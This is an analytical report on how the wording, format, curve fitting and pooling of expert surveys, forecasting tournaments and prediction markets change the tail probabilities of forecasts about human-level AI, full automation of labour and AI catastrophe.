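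| Tail | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 23% | 10% |
| HLMI after 40 years or never | 23% | 50% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 5% | 2% |
| FAOL after 50 years or never | 77% | 90% |

For HLMI, the fixed-years wording cuts the early tail by more than half and more than doubles the late tail. A government that planned to start preparing once the chance of HLMI within ten years reached 15% would act on the answers to the other wording but not on the fixed-years answers.

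Grace and colleagues also pooled each group's answers into a curve. The fixed-probabilities curve reaches 50% after 17 years and the fixed-years curve after 34. This 17-year difference due to wording is larger than the 13-year fall in the overall median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a year of rapid AI progress.

Adamczewski finds the same effect for a more ordinary milestone, automating the job of a retail salesperson. When respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. When they were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, about 85% gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance.

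### Why the wording might matter

Grace and colleagues weighted the two wordings equally in their pooled forecasts because they do not know which is more accurate. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also gave later forecasts for AI when asked about fixed years, so the cause is probably not peculiar to AI experts. Nobody has established what it is, but some explanations fit the answers better than others.

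Laboratory research suggests one explanation for the difference. Someone who names the years with a 10% and a 90% chance is producing a range, while someone who gives the chance by 2043 is judging a range that the organiser chose. Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges. If that were the whole explanation, the fixed-years group should have given more probability to both tails, but it gave less to the early one. Its HLMI forecast also isn't wider in proportional terms. The wait doubled from 5 years to 10 for a 10% chance and from 20 to 40 for a 50% chance, so the wording seems to have stretched the whole timeline by the same factor.

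Asking for a year may also suggest that the event will happen. A respondent who sees more than a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives can't truthfully name any year for the 90% point. Respondents could type "never", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years, but hardly anyone did. The average answer for the 90% point was 457,000 years, which is what four such answers among 875 people would produce. It seems unlikely that so few AI researchers had serious doubts that HLMI would ever arrive. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a "never" box to remind respondents of the option.

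This could explain the thin late tail under the fixed-probabilities wording, but the early tail may need a different explanation. Someone asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years can think of today's systems, see no clear route and write a very low number. If asked instead for the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance, they have to accept that early arrival has some chance and decide only when.

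Some respondents also misread the fixed-years question and gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, as though the dates marked separate periods. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance of HLMI in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 60% in the 20 after that. The correct answers are 10%, 40% and 100%, but this person would write 10%, 30% and 60%, which records a forecast that is much too late. The organisers removed such answers only if the respondent also gave falling probabilities elsewhere, so some such errors probably remain in the data.

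Partition dependence, the drift towards equal probabilities for every option, is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups. The three dates in the fixed-years question about HLMI divide the future into four periods, so an even split would give cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Those figures are almost the same as the fixed-probabilities group's timeline, so a drift towards an even split would have brought the two groups' answers together.

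Each respondent saw only one wording, so the survey can't show how many would have contradicted themselves if they had seen both. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. If the purists are right, many respondents had no settled tail probability to report, even if they answered sincerely. An organiser could ask each person both questions and have them resolve any conflict, but that would take longer than the 16 minutes the organisers allowed the typical respondent for the whole survey.

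### Two names for nearly the same event

Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI changes the forecast even more. In 2023 the pooled median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

This order is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Yet when respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median chance by 2043 was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

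Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who expected a war or an economic collapse might have given later dates for FAOL. But this can't explain much of the gap. Even if a disruption made human-level AI impossible, respondents would have had to give one a 93% chance of happening by 2043 to lower the probability from 30% to 2%.

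Respondents may also have given late dates because occupations made them think of physical work, but their answers to another question suggest this wasn't the main reason. Just before the FAOL question, the organisers asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If physical work were the main reason for the late dates, more respondents should have named builders and plumbers.

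That exercise may have caused part of the gap. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for their own hardest case, and finally for all occupations. The HLMI question also covers everything people do, but it doesn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest example. The organisers could test this by dropping the earlier questions for half of the FAOL group.

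Some respondents probably thought about adoption despite the instruction. In their review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Busy respondents could have read the question the same way these specialists did. Considering adoption could easily add decades to a forecast, because firms and regulators may keep people in jobs that machines could do.

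For a third estimate, the organisers asked researchers how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they joined it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only modestly supports the earlier date, because many areas of AI could reach human level long before machines can do every task.

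Readers mostly see only the earlier forecast, HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, acknowledged that her own headline figure was biased because it left out FAOL. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI forecast reaches a 10% chance by 2027, while the FAOL forecast reaches it by 2037. Omitting FAOL affects the late tail much more, since that forecast gives a 50% chance that human-level AI comes after 2116.

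### Exact zeros, round numbers and excluded disasters

At least half of the fixed-years respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, and at least 15% gave it 0% within 50 years. Most of these answers were probably small probabilities rounded down, although taken literally they claim certainty. Rounding does the most damage in the tails, because changing 2% to 0% rules the event out, which matters far more than changing 32% to 30%.

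The average answer for ten years was 6%, and this early tail came entirely from the respondents who gave more than 0%. Opinions about HLMI varied even more. At least 15% of respondents gave it no chance within ten years, and at least 15% gave it 50% or more.

More than a quarter of respondents were equally certain in the other direction, giving a 100% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073, which leaves no late tail.

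The fixed-probabilities wording avoids exact zeros because it includes no probability below 10%, but this also means it provides no direct evidence about smaller tails. A respondent who gives a 10% chance within five years could believe that the chance within one year is 3% or one in a million.

Giving people a finer scale may also bias their answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. The examples may have helped people express tiny probabilities they already believed, or may have led them to think that tiny answers were expected.

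AI researchers' answers about extinction varied much less with wording, although the organisers didn't test the effect of examples of rare odds. In 2023, 47% of those asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave it at least a 10% chance. The share was 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 51% when it specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause extinction. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be due to chance.

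The instruction to assume undisrupted science removes part of the late tail for HLMI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would delay HLMI beyond 2063. Including it would raise the probability of HLMI arriving after 2063 from 23% to 31% in the fixed-probabilities group and from 50% to 55% in the fixed-years group. The instruction is reasonable for a question about the difficulty of AI research, but planners who need the overall chance of a late arrival have to add the chance of such delays themselves. They also have to guess whether respondents counted a deliberate pause in AI development as a disruption.

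### How the answers have moved

The table below gives the pooled forecasts from the first three editions, which combine both wordings.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the 10% date only two. Measured from each survey year, however, both waits shrank by roughly 40%, from 38 years to 24 for a 50% chance and from seven years to four for a 10% chance.

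Sampling error is unlikely to explain the change in the HLMI median. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording, the typical date for a 50% chance moved 12 years earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 17 years. Adding more conferences also made little difference, since respondents from the original two gave almost the same HLMI median as the others. The FAOL figures are less reliable because only 202 people answered that question in 2022 and 97 in 2016.

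Forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) have shortened more at the late tail than at the early one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance in the 2016 survey. By 2023, those waits were 40, 70 and 100 years.

Each edition surveyed a largely different group, so these changes don't show how often individuals change their minds. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues re-contacted some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 and found that the group's combined median for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The panel was so small that this 14-year change was not statistically significant. Even an unchanged median would be weak evidence of stable opinions, because some people could have moved to earlier dates while others moved to later ones.

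AI Impacts ran the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The title, which describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought", suggests that the overall forecasts moved earlier again, but the forecast for at least one milestone seems to have moved later. In 2023, the pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics by about 2050. Todd reports a median of about 2054 from the 2024 survey for the same milestone, which AI reached in 2026.

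## How panels, tournaments and platforms cut or keep the tails

The AI Impacts surveys let respondents write almost any year or probability. Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and online platforms are often stricter. Their organisers may set in advance the latest date a forecaster can give, the smallest probability or the shape of the curve, or they may offer a short menu of possible futures. Any of these limits can make the reported tail smaller or larger than the one the forecaster believes.

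### Last dates and missing "never" boxes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and AI progress. Rose Hadshar and the institute describe two of the tournament's questions about advanced AI. In one, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The median superforecaster gave a 5% chance of this by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 95% by 2120. In the other, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

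The Bostrom answers leave 25% for AGI after 2100 or never, while the dates for the tests leave only 5% for everything after 2120. If the two milestones were the same event, 20% of the probability would have to fall between 2100 and 2120, which would be strange. The milestones differ, and the tests may be easier, but the wording probably contributed to the gap. Asking for a year may suggest, as in the AI Impacts surveys, that the event will happen.

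The definition of the milestone mattered even more. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070, where AGI meant AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or cause an equally profound change. That is lower than the 21% for Bostrom's affirmation, even though the deadline is 20 years later. When the milestone was a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy, the median fell to 3.8%. Forecasters in this survey were not rewarded for accuracy and did not discuss their forecasts with each other, so the definition may not explain the whole drop from 21%.

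A closed upper bound changes the early tail as well as the late one. Suppose a platform accepts only dates up to 2100, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI comes later or never. They have to spread 100% of the probability over years to which they assign only 80%, so every figure grows by a quarter, and a 10% chance by 2030 becomes 12.5%. These are the answers they would give if told to assume that AGI arrives by 2100, but a reader wouldn't know about that assumption.

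Metaculus solved most of this problem by allowing open ranges, which let forecasters put probability beyond either end, as its *Numerical question updates* describes. Under the current rules in its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus scores an outcome outside the range as a yes-or-no question about whether the value would fall there. The platform records how much probability lies beyond the bound but not where, so if the range ends in 2100, a forecaster who expects AGI in 2110 and one who expects it never to arrive can enter identical forecasts and receive identical scores. The Swift Centre's forecasting tool also lets people state the percentage that lies outside the range and draw the rest of the curve by hand.

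A question's resolution rules can cut the early tail of a forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert on the panel (LEAP) gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2040. A solution counts only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, credibly reports it. Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Because of that wait, the question could resolve "no" even if AI solved one of the problems well before the end of 2027. A forecaster who expected both an early solution and the delay should have given a low number, which readers would have mistaken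 for doubt about AI.

### The shape of the curve

To forecast a date on Metaculus, people drag a slider that moves and stretches a bell-shaped curve. They can combine up to four curves and weight each one. The platform originally used the normal distribution, then switched to the logistic, which has slightly heavier tails. If a normal and a logistic curve have the same central 90% range, the chance of an outcome more than twice as far above the middle as the range's upper limit is 0.05% for the normal curve and 0.28% for the logistic.

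A single symmetrical curve fits AGI dates poorly. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives within seven years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 30. On an axis of ordinary calendar years, a logistic curve with those two quantiles puts 34% of its probability in the past. Cutting off the past and rescaling the rest would move the median from seven years to 14. To keep the median near seven, the forecaster would have to narrow the curve and lose much of the late tail, or add a second curve for late arrival.

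A logarithmic axis, on which each doubling of the wait has the same width, allows a long late tail without putting any probability in the past. Metaculus questions can use such a scale, according to a guide for programmers on skills.sh. But because the curve is symmetric on this axis, the median and the late tail determine the early tail. If the median is seven years and the 90% quantile is 30, the 10% quantile must be 7 × 7/30, or about 1.6 years. The forecaster has therefore given a 10% chance of AGI within about 20 months, perhaps without having thought about it.

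Metaculus also limits how confident anyone can be, which stops forecasters from leaving the tails completely empty but doesn't make the tails accurate. Before scoring, it adds a uniform layer to every curve, one-hundredth as high as a flat forecast, which prevents the extreme losses that the logarithmic score would otherwise impose. It also caps the height of a curve at about 35 times that of a flat forecast. On a linear axis covering 100 years, someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2028 would have to spread their forecast over nearly three years.

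LEAP avoids fixed shapes by asking for quantiles, but it usually asks for only the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, with a one-in-four chance of more than 35%. Anyone who wants to know what the expert thinks has a 5% chance has to choose a curve and extend it beyond these answers.

### Small probabilities and market prices

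For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. Some honest answers about AI catastrophes fall below that minimum. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives LEAP experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Metaculus would accept both, but not the median expert's 0.08% for a world where AI progress is slow. Rounding that up to 0.1% does little harm, but someone who believes the chance is one in a million would have to overstate it a thousandfold.

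Prediction markets have no such floor, but interest rates can distort their prices near zero and one. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2030 if AGI has arrived by then, and every trader believes the chance is 1%. The market pays no interest on the money it holds, but traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, which would turn $1 into about $1.17 over four years.

A trader who thinks the contract is overpriced can buy "no", which pays $1 if AGI hasn't arrived. Its expected payout is 99 cents, so it beats the alternative investment only if it costs less than 0.99/1.17, or about 85 cents. This means that betting against "yes" is worthwhile only when "yes" trades above about 15 cents. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only below 0.01/1.17, or about 0.9 cents. Any price between 0.9 and 15 cents can therefore persist, even though everyone agrees that the chance is 1%. Similarly, a contract on an event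 with a 99% chance could stay at 85 cents.

The gap disappears if the market pays the same interest as other investments, but fees create another. With a fee of one cent per contract, the price could stay anywhere between zero and two cents even if the contract settled tomorrow. A price of 10 cents for AGI by 2030 is therefore weak evidence of a 10% chance, particularly on a market that pays no interest.

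Disputes over resolution rules also distort small probabilities. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that people on prediction markets and Metaculus try to exploit the wording of resolution criteria. If an event has a 0.1% chance and there is a 0.5% chance that the question resolves "yes" on a technicality, the correct forecast for the question is about 0.6%, most of which comes from the technicality.

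### Assuming that AGI arrives

LEAP's headline median of 2050 for AGI, from April and May 2026, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before then, so the unconditional median is later.

The overall median is the date when the conditional curve reaches 50% divided by the chance that AGI arrives at all. Here that level is 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%). The conditional curve rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so if it rises evenly, it passes 62.5% around 2058. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of arrival, with the same conditional dates.

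| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Overall median |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 80% | about 2058 |
| 67% | about 2065 |
| 50% | 2100 |
| Below 50% | after 2100 or none |

Two forecasters could both give 2050 as their median, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, even if one thinks arrival by then is certain and the other thinks it unlikely. Assuming arrival by 2100 raises the early tail, the probability of AGI by 2039, only from 20% to 25%, but it removes from the late tail the 20% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never.

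Multiplying the medians of separate answers can also give a figure that no typical panelist believes. Suppose three panelists give these answers:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the panelists' median overall probability is 27%. An organiser who has the individual answers can avoid this error by multiplying each panelist's figures together before taking the median.

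Because the question resolves on a vote of LEAP's panelists, forecasters have to predict both the technology and the vote. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, and that the panel has a 70% chance of recognising it in time if it does and a 3% chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't. Their honest answer is 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 4.3%, and over two-thirds of that comes from the chance of a false declaration. Panelists could also disagree about the definition, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares the AI system with a 90th-percentile professional in the main text but with the best human performance in a footnote.

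Forecasters can publish figures with and without an assumption. The forecasting group Samotsvety assumed in some of its AGI forecasts that no catastrophe would happen first, and labelled the forecasts made without this assumption, including a 73% chance of AGI by 2100. For some questions, Metaculus collects one curve for the case where an event happens and another for the case where it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance if governments agree to a long pause and 45% if they don't, and thinks a pause has a 20% chance. The overall probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 45%, or 38%. A reader who disagrees about the pause can replace the 20% and recalculate.

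### Three scenarios for 2030

In LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and compresses years of research into months or less. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

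Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario describes a great deal of progress. Panelists had no option for stagnation, so the set of scenarios could have led them to treat rapid improvement as the minimum. Bouchard gave the slow scenario's capabilities less than a 0.1% chance. That now looks far too low for the software part, since by May 2026 a model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take human experts about three hours. But the objection to the set of scenarios doesn't depend on how AI has progressed since.

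Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that panelists had to choose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" included anything slower. Murphy added that the question wasn't meant to measure extreme possibilities and that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring. Some people had complained that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the experts would have given "slow" more than 28% if they had found it demanding. Bouchard answered that a high figure could just as easily have been cited as evidence that the wording did no harm, so only a test with different lists of scenarios could show whether it had.

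Bouchard is right that one version of a question can't reveal the effect of its wording. This menu could plausibly have raised the extremes by pulling answers towards equal shares. The experts' averages were 28% for slow progress, 49% for the middle option and 23% for rapid progress, not far from an even split. If that pull made up 30% of each answer, as in the earlier example of partition dependence, the underlying figure for rapid progress would be about 19%. Because "slow" includes stagnation, as Murphy says in the menu's defence, the 28% doesn't show how likely the panel thought stagnation was.

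A more serious error was reporting the 23% and the other answers as probabilities, when the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will say yes if it has, and almost none if it hasn't, so someone who thinks the chance of an eruption is only 51% could predict a share of 100%.

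titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. If answers receive a penalty equal to the squared error, the best answer is the average share across the possible outcomes. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it anyway. The best answer is pa + (1 − p)b. The table shows what an answer of 23% could mean.

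| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress implied by 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

A forecaster who thought rapid progress was impossible might still answer 10%, because some panelists would disagree with the rest. If the penalty were the absolute error instead, the best answer would be the median share. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 23% chance would then report the share they expected without it, and their answer would not reflect that 23%.

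Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted to misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. The institute corrected the report's wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format, arguing that a future vote can be scored, unlike a vague scenario, and that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any individual's. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

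A predicted share of the vote isn't a probability, although the need to score forecasts is a good reason to ask about the vote. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a question that the organiser can score, such as the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The 2026 AGI question came closer to this by asking for the probability that a majority would agree.

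### A scale that stops at ten

LEAP has also asked its panelists how important AI will be by the end of 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Panelists divide their probability among Levels 5 to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event that alters the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

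| Group, spring 2026 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

Experts gave Levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 32% in the summer of 2025 and 35% in 2026. The expected level rose by 0.20 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and by 0.39 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

The experts' expected level of about 8, comparable to electricity, hides the upper tail. The scale is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes. If each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, and a Level 8 technology counts as 1, the experts' probabilities give an average impact of about 14. Level 10 accounts for 80% of that average, although it has only 11% of the probability.

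Because the scale stops at Level 10, the panel's answers would look the same even if a tenth of the probability there belonged on a Level 11, which would raise the average impact by about 70%. That figure assumes that each level has ten times the impact of the one below, and a smaller factor would make the tail less important. Level 10 also covers both human extinction and an end to disease and poverty.

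Panelists disagree even about where AI stands today. Some with high forecasts think it has already reached Level 7 or 8, while many with low forecasts put it at Level 5 or 6. Part of their disagreement about 2040 is therefore about how to read the scale. The institute considers the question too subjective to resolve, so it gives prizes for well-explained answers instead.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

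The largest known effect of format on a tail probability comes from the experiment with college graduates mentioned earlier, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. Bouchard reports that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, or 1 in 20. Among people who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

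In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government could use the first figure to justify a vast programme, but it couldn't justify any action with the second.

The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell from these medians which mattered more. On a percentage scale, a respondent who means "very unlikely" will probably write a small whole number, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Someone who has just read about lightning strikes may start from one in a million and decide that extinction is even less likely. Neither answer necessarily reflects a probability that the respondent held beforehand.

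The lower answer is not necessarily the honest one, because a total extinction risk of 1 in 15 million from 2023 to 2100, or less than one in a billion a year, is hard to defend. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly 1 in 13,000 over the same 77 years, about a thousand times higher. Humans are unusually widespread and adaptable, which lowers their risk, but they have also built nuclear weapons, which raise it.

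Murphy regards the result as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, distinct from the general effects of wording. That distinction is fair, since a change of format is unlikely to turn a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 into one in a million. But forecasts of AI catastrophe do involve these hard-to-measure probabilities, and LEAP reports them as percentages. Experts who work with probabilities may, however, be less easily swayed by format than college graduates.

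### Why direct questions and ranges err in opposite directions

People tend to set ranges that leave too little probability in the tails, yet they overstate some rare dangers when asked about them directly. The theory that people judge from small mental samples could explain both. Suppose a forecaster imagines four possible futures for AI, drawn at random. An outcome with a 5% chance will be missing from that sample 81% of the time, so the forecaster's range will usually leave it out. If an organiser then asks about that outcome by name, the forecaster has five futures in mind and, judging by counting them, would give it 20%.

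The probability scale can add to the inflation. A person who believes the chance is 0.1% can understate it by at most 0.1 percentage points but can overstate it by almost 100. If 19 people answer 0.1% and one misreads the question and answers 50%, the average is 2.6%. The median stays at 0.1%, which makes it the safer summary of answers about rare events, unless the person who gave the high answer understood the danger better than the others did.

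Direct questions don't always inflate small probabilities. In the AI Impacts survey, they produced many answers of zero for full automation of labor and a smaller early tail for high-level machine intelligence. Perhaps people overestimate the probability of an event they can easily picture, such as an AI disaster they have seen in films, and underestimate it when they can't think how the event would happen. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on AI questions, so an organiser shouldn't apply a standard correction in either direction.

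### A checklist for writing a question

1. Define the milestone so that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it has happened. State whether it concerns what AI can do, how widely people use it or when an institution recognises it.
2. Ask for the chance that it ever happens before asking for dates. Offer "never" as a visible answer and keep it separate from "after 2100".
3. Leave the range open at both ends unless an outcome beyond it is impossible. Record how much probability lies outside each end.
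4. Write every assumption next to the result, including the absence of war, catastrophe or a deliberate pause. Collect the probability of the assumption too, and multiply each person's answers before combining them.
5. Let forecasters draw a lopsided curve or combine several. Show them the 5% and 95% quantiles that their curve implies, and let them change either one without moving the other.
6. Include stagnation and progress beyond the fastest scenario in any menu. Give random halves of the panel different menus.
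7. If a vote decides the outcome, ask separately for the probability of the event and the probability of the vote. Don't report a predicted share of voters as either.
8. For probabilities below about 1%, accept answers both as percentages and as "1 in X". Show each person their answer in the other form before they confirm it, and test any examples of rare events on only half of the group.
9. Ask for important tails both as a date and as a probability. Show forecasters any conflict between their answers, and keep the original answers as well as the revised ones.
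10. On a market, publish the fees, the interest paid on deposits and the range of beliefs that could support the current price.

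## How fitting and pooling change the tails

Even when a question is carefully worded, each forecaster usually gives only a few numbers, such as the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. To publish a single timeline, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Either step can add or remove tail probability even though no forecaster's beliefs have changed.

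### Drawing a curve through three answers

Analysts of the AI Impacts surveys used to fit each researcher's three answers with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has two parameters. Two parameters are enough to match two answers exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski examined the fits for the 2023 survey and found that the typical one was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years. The fitted curve gave it 99.98%, so the chance of a later arrival fell from 10% to 0.02%.

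The analysts' way of measuring error caused part of the problem. They chose the curve that minimized the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. By that measure, moving an answer from 90% to 99.98% is no worse than moving it from 50% to 60%, since both gaps are about ten percentage points. The worst fits matched two answers almost perfectly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

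Adamczewski recommends fitting with log loss instead, treating the stated probability as the forecaster's belief and the fitted probability as the report. Moving 90% to 99.98% then raises the expected loss 0.53 nats above its minimum, while moving 50% to 60% raises it by only 0.02. Refitting the gamma curves with log loss removed the extreme errors, and a more flexible type of curve passed through all three answers.

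Neither change made much difference to the pooled curve, and Adamczewski admits not fully understanding why. This may be partly because averaging dilutes the errors. If 15% of the fitted curves were ten points too high in some year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high. That hardly shows on a graph from 0% to 100%, but it matters to someone who needs to know whether the chance of a very late arrival is 1% or 2.5%.

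Even a curve that matches every answer is a guess outside the range of those answers. The three standard curves below all give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50, which were the median answers to the fixed-probabilities wording in 2023.

| Curve | HLMI within 5 years | HLMI after 100 years | HLMI after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 11% | 0.3% | 0.00007% |
| Log-normal | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
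| Log-logistic | 3.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within five years, so only the Weibull curve fits the early answer well. But the Weibull curve makes arrival after 200 years over 5,000 times less likely than the log-logistic curve does, and the survey answers don't show which is closer to what respondents believe. A 1% tail read off a fitted curve therefore depends mostly on which curve the analyst chose.

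### Combining probabilities

Suppose five forecasters give AGI by 2030 a chance of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The table shows the pooled probability under five common rules. In the formulas, p is a forecaster's probability and o is the odds, p/(1 − p).

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers, then average the rest | 2.2% |
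| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), converted back to a probability | 1.6% |
| Median | The middle answer | 1% |
| Extremized geometric mean | The pooled odds raised to a power above 1, here 1.5 | 0.2% |

The highest result is 35 times the lowest. A government that acts once the chance of AGI by 2030 reaches 5% would act only if it used the linear pool.

The linear pool is an average of the forecasters' probabilities, sometimes weighted. It never falls below any forecaster's probability multiplied by their weight, so the person who said 30% guarantees a result of at least 6%. Making a very low answer even lower hardly changes the pool. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters say 1% and 10%, and the linear pool is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

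The geometric mean of odds works well when a forecaster has a good reason for a very low answer, but it doesn't work when forecasters claim certainty. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, and if someone else says 100%, the result is undefined. The AI Impacts surveys contain many answers of both kinds, so Adamczewski couldn't apply the rule to them directly.

One remedy is winsorizing, or replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones. The result depends heavily on the replacement values. If nine forecasters say 10% and one says 0%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled probability of 8.0%, while replacing it with one in a million gives 3.4%. On the survey data, the geometric mean roughly matched the linear pool when Adamczewski raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%.

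The median doesn't depend on how far away the outer answers are. In the example, it would stay at 1% even if the highest answer rose from 30% to 99%. Trimming the outer answers has a similar but milder effect. An analyst pooling whole distributions can also trim the middle ones, which widens the pooled distribution.

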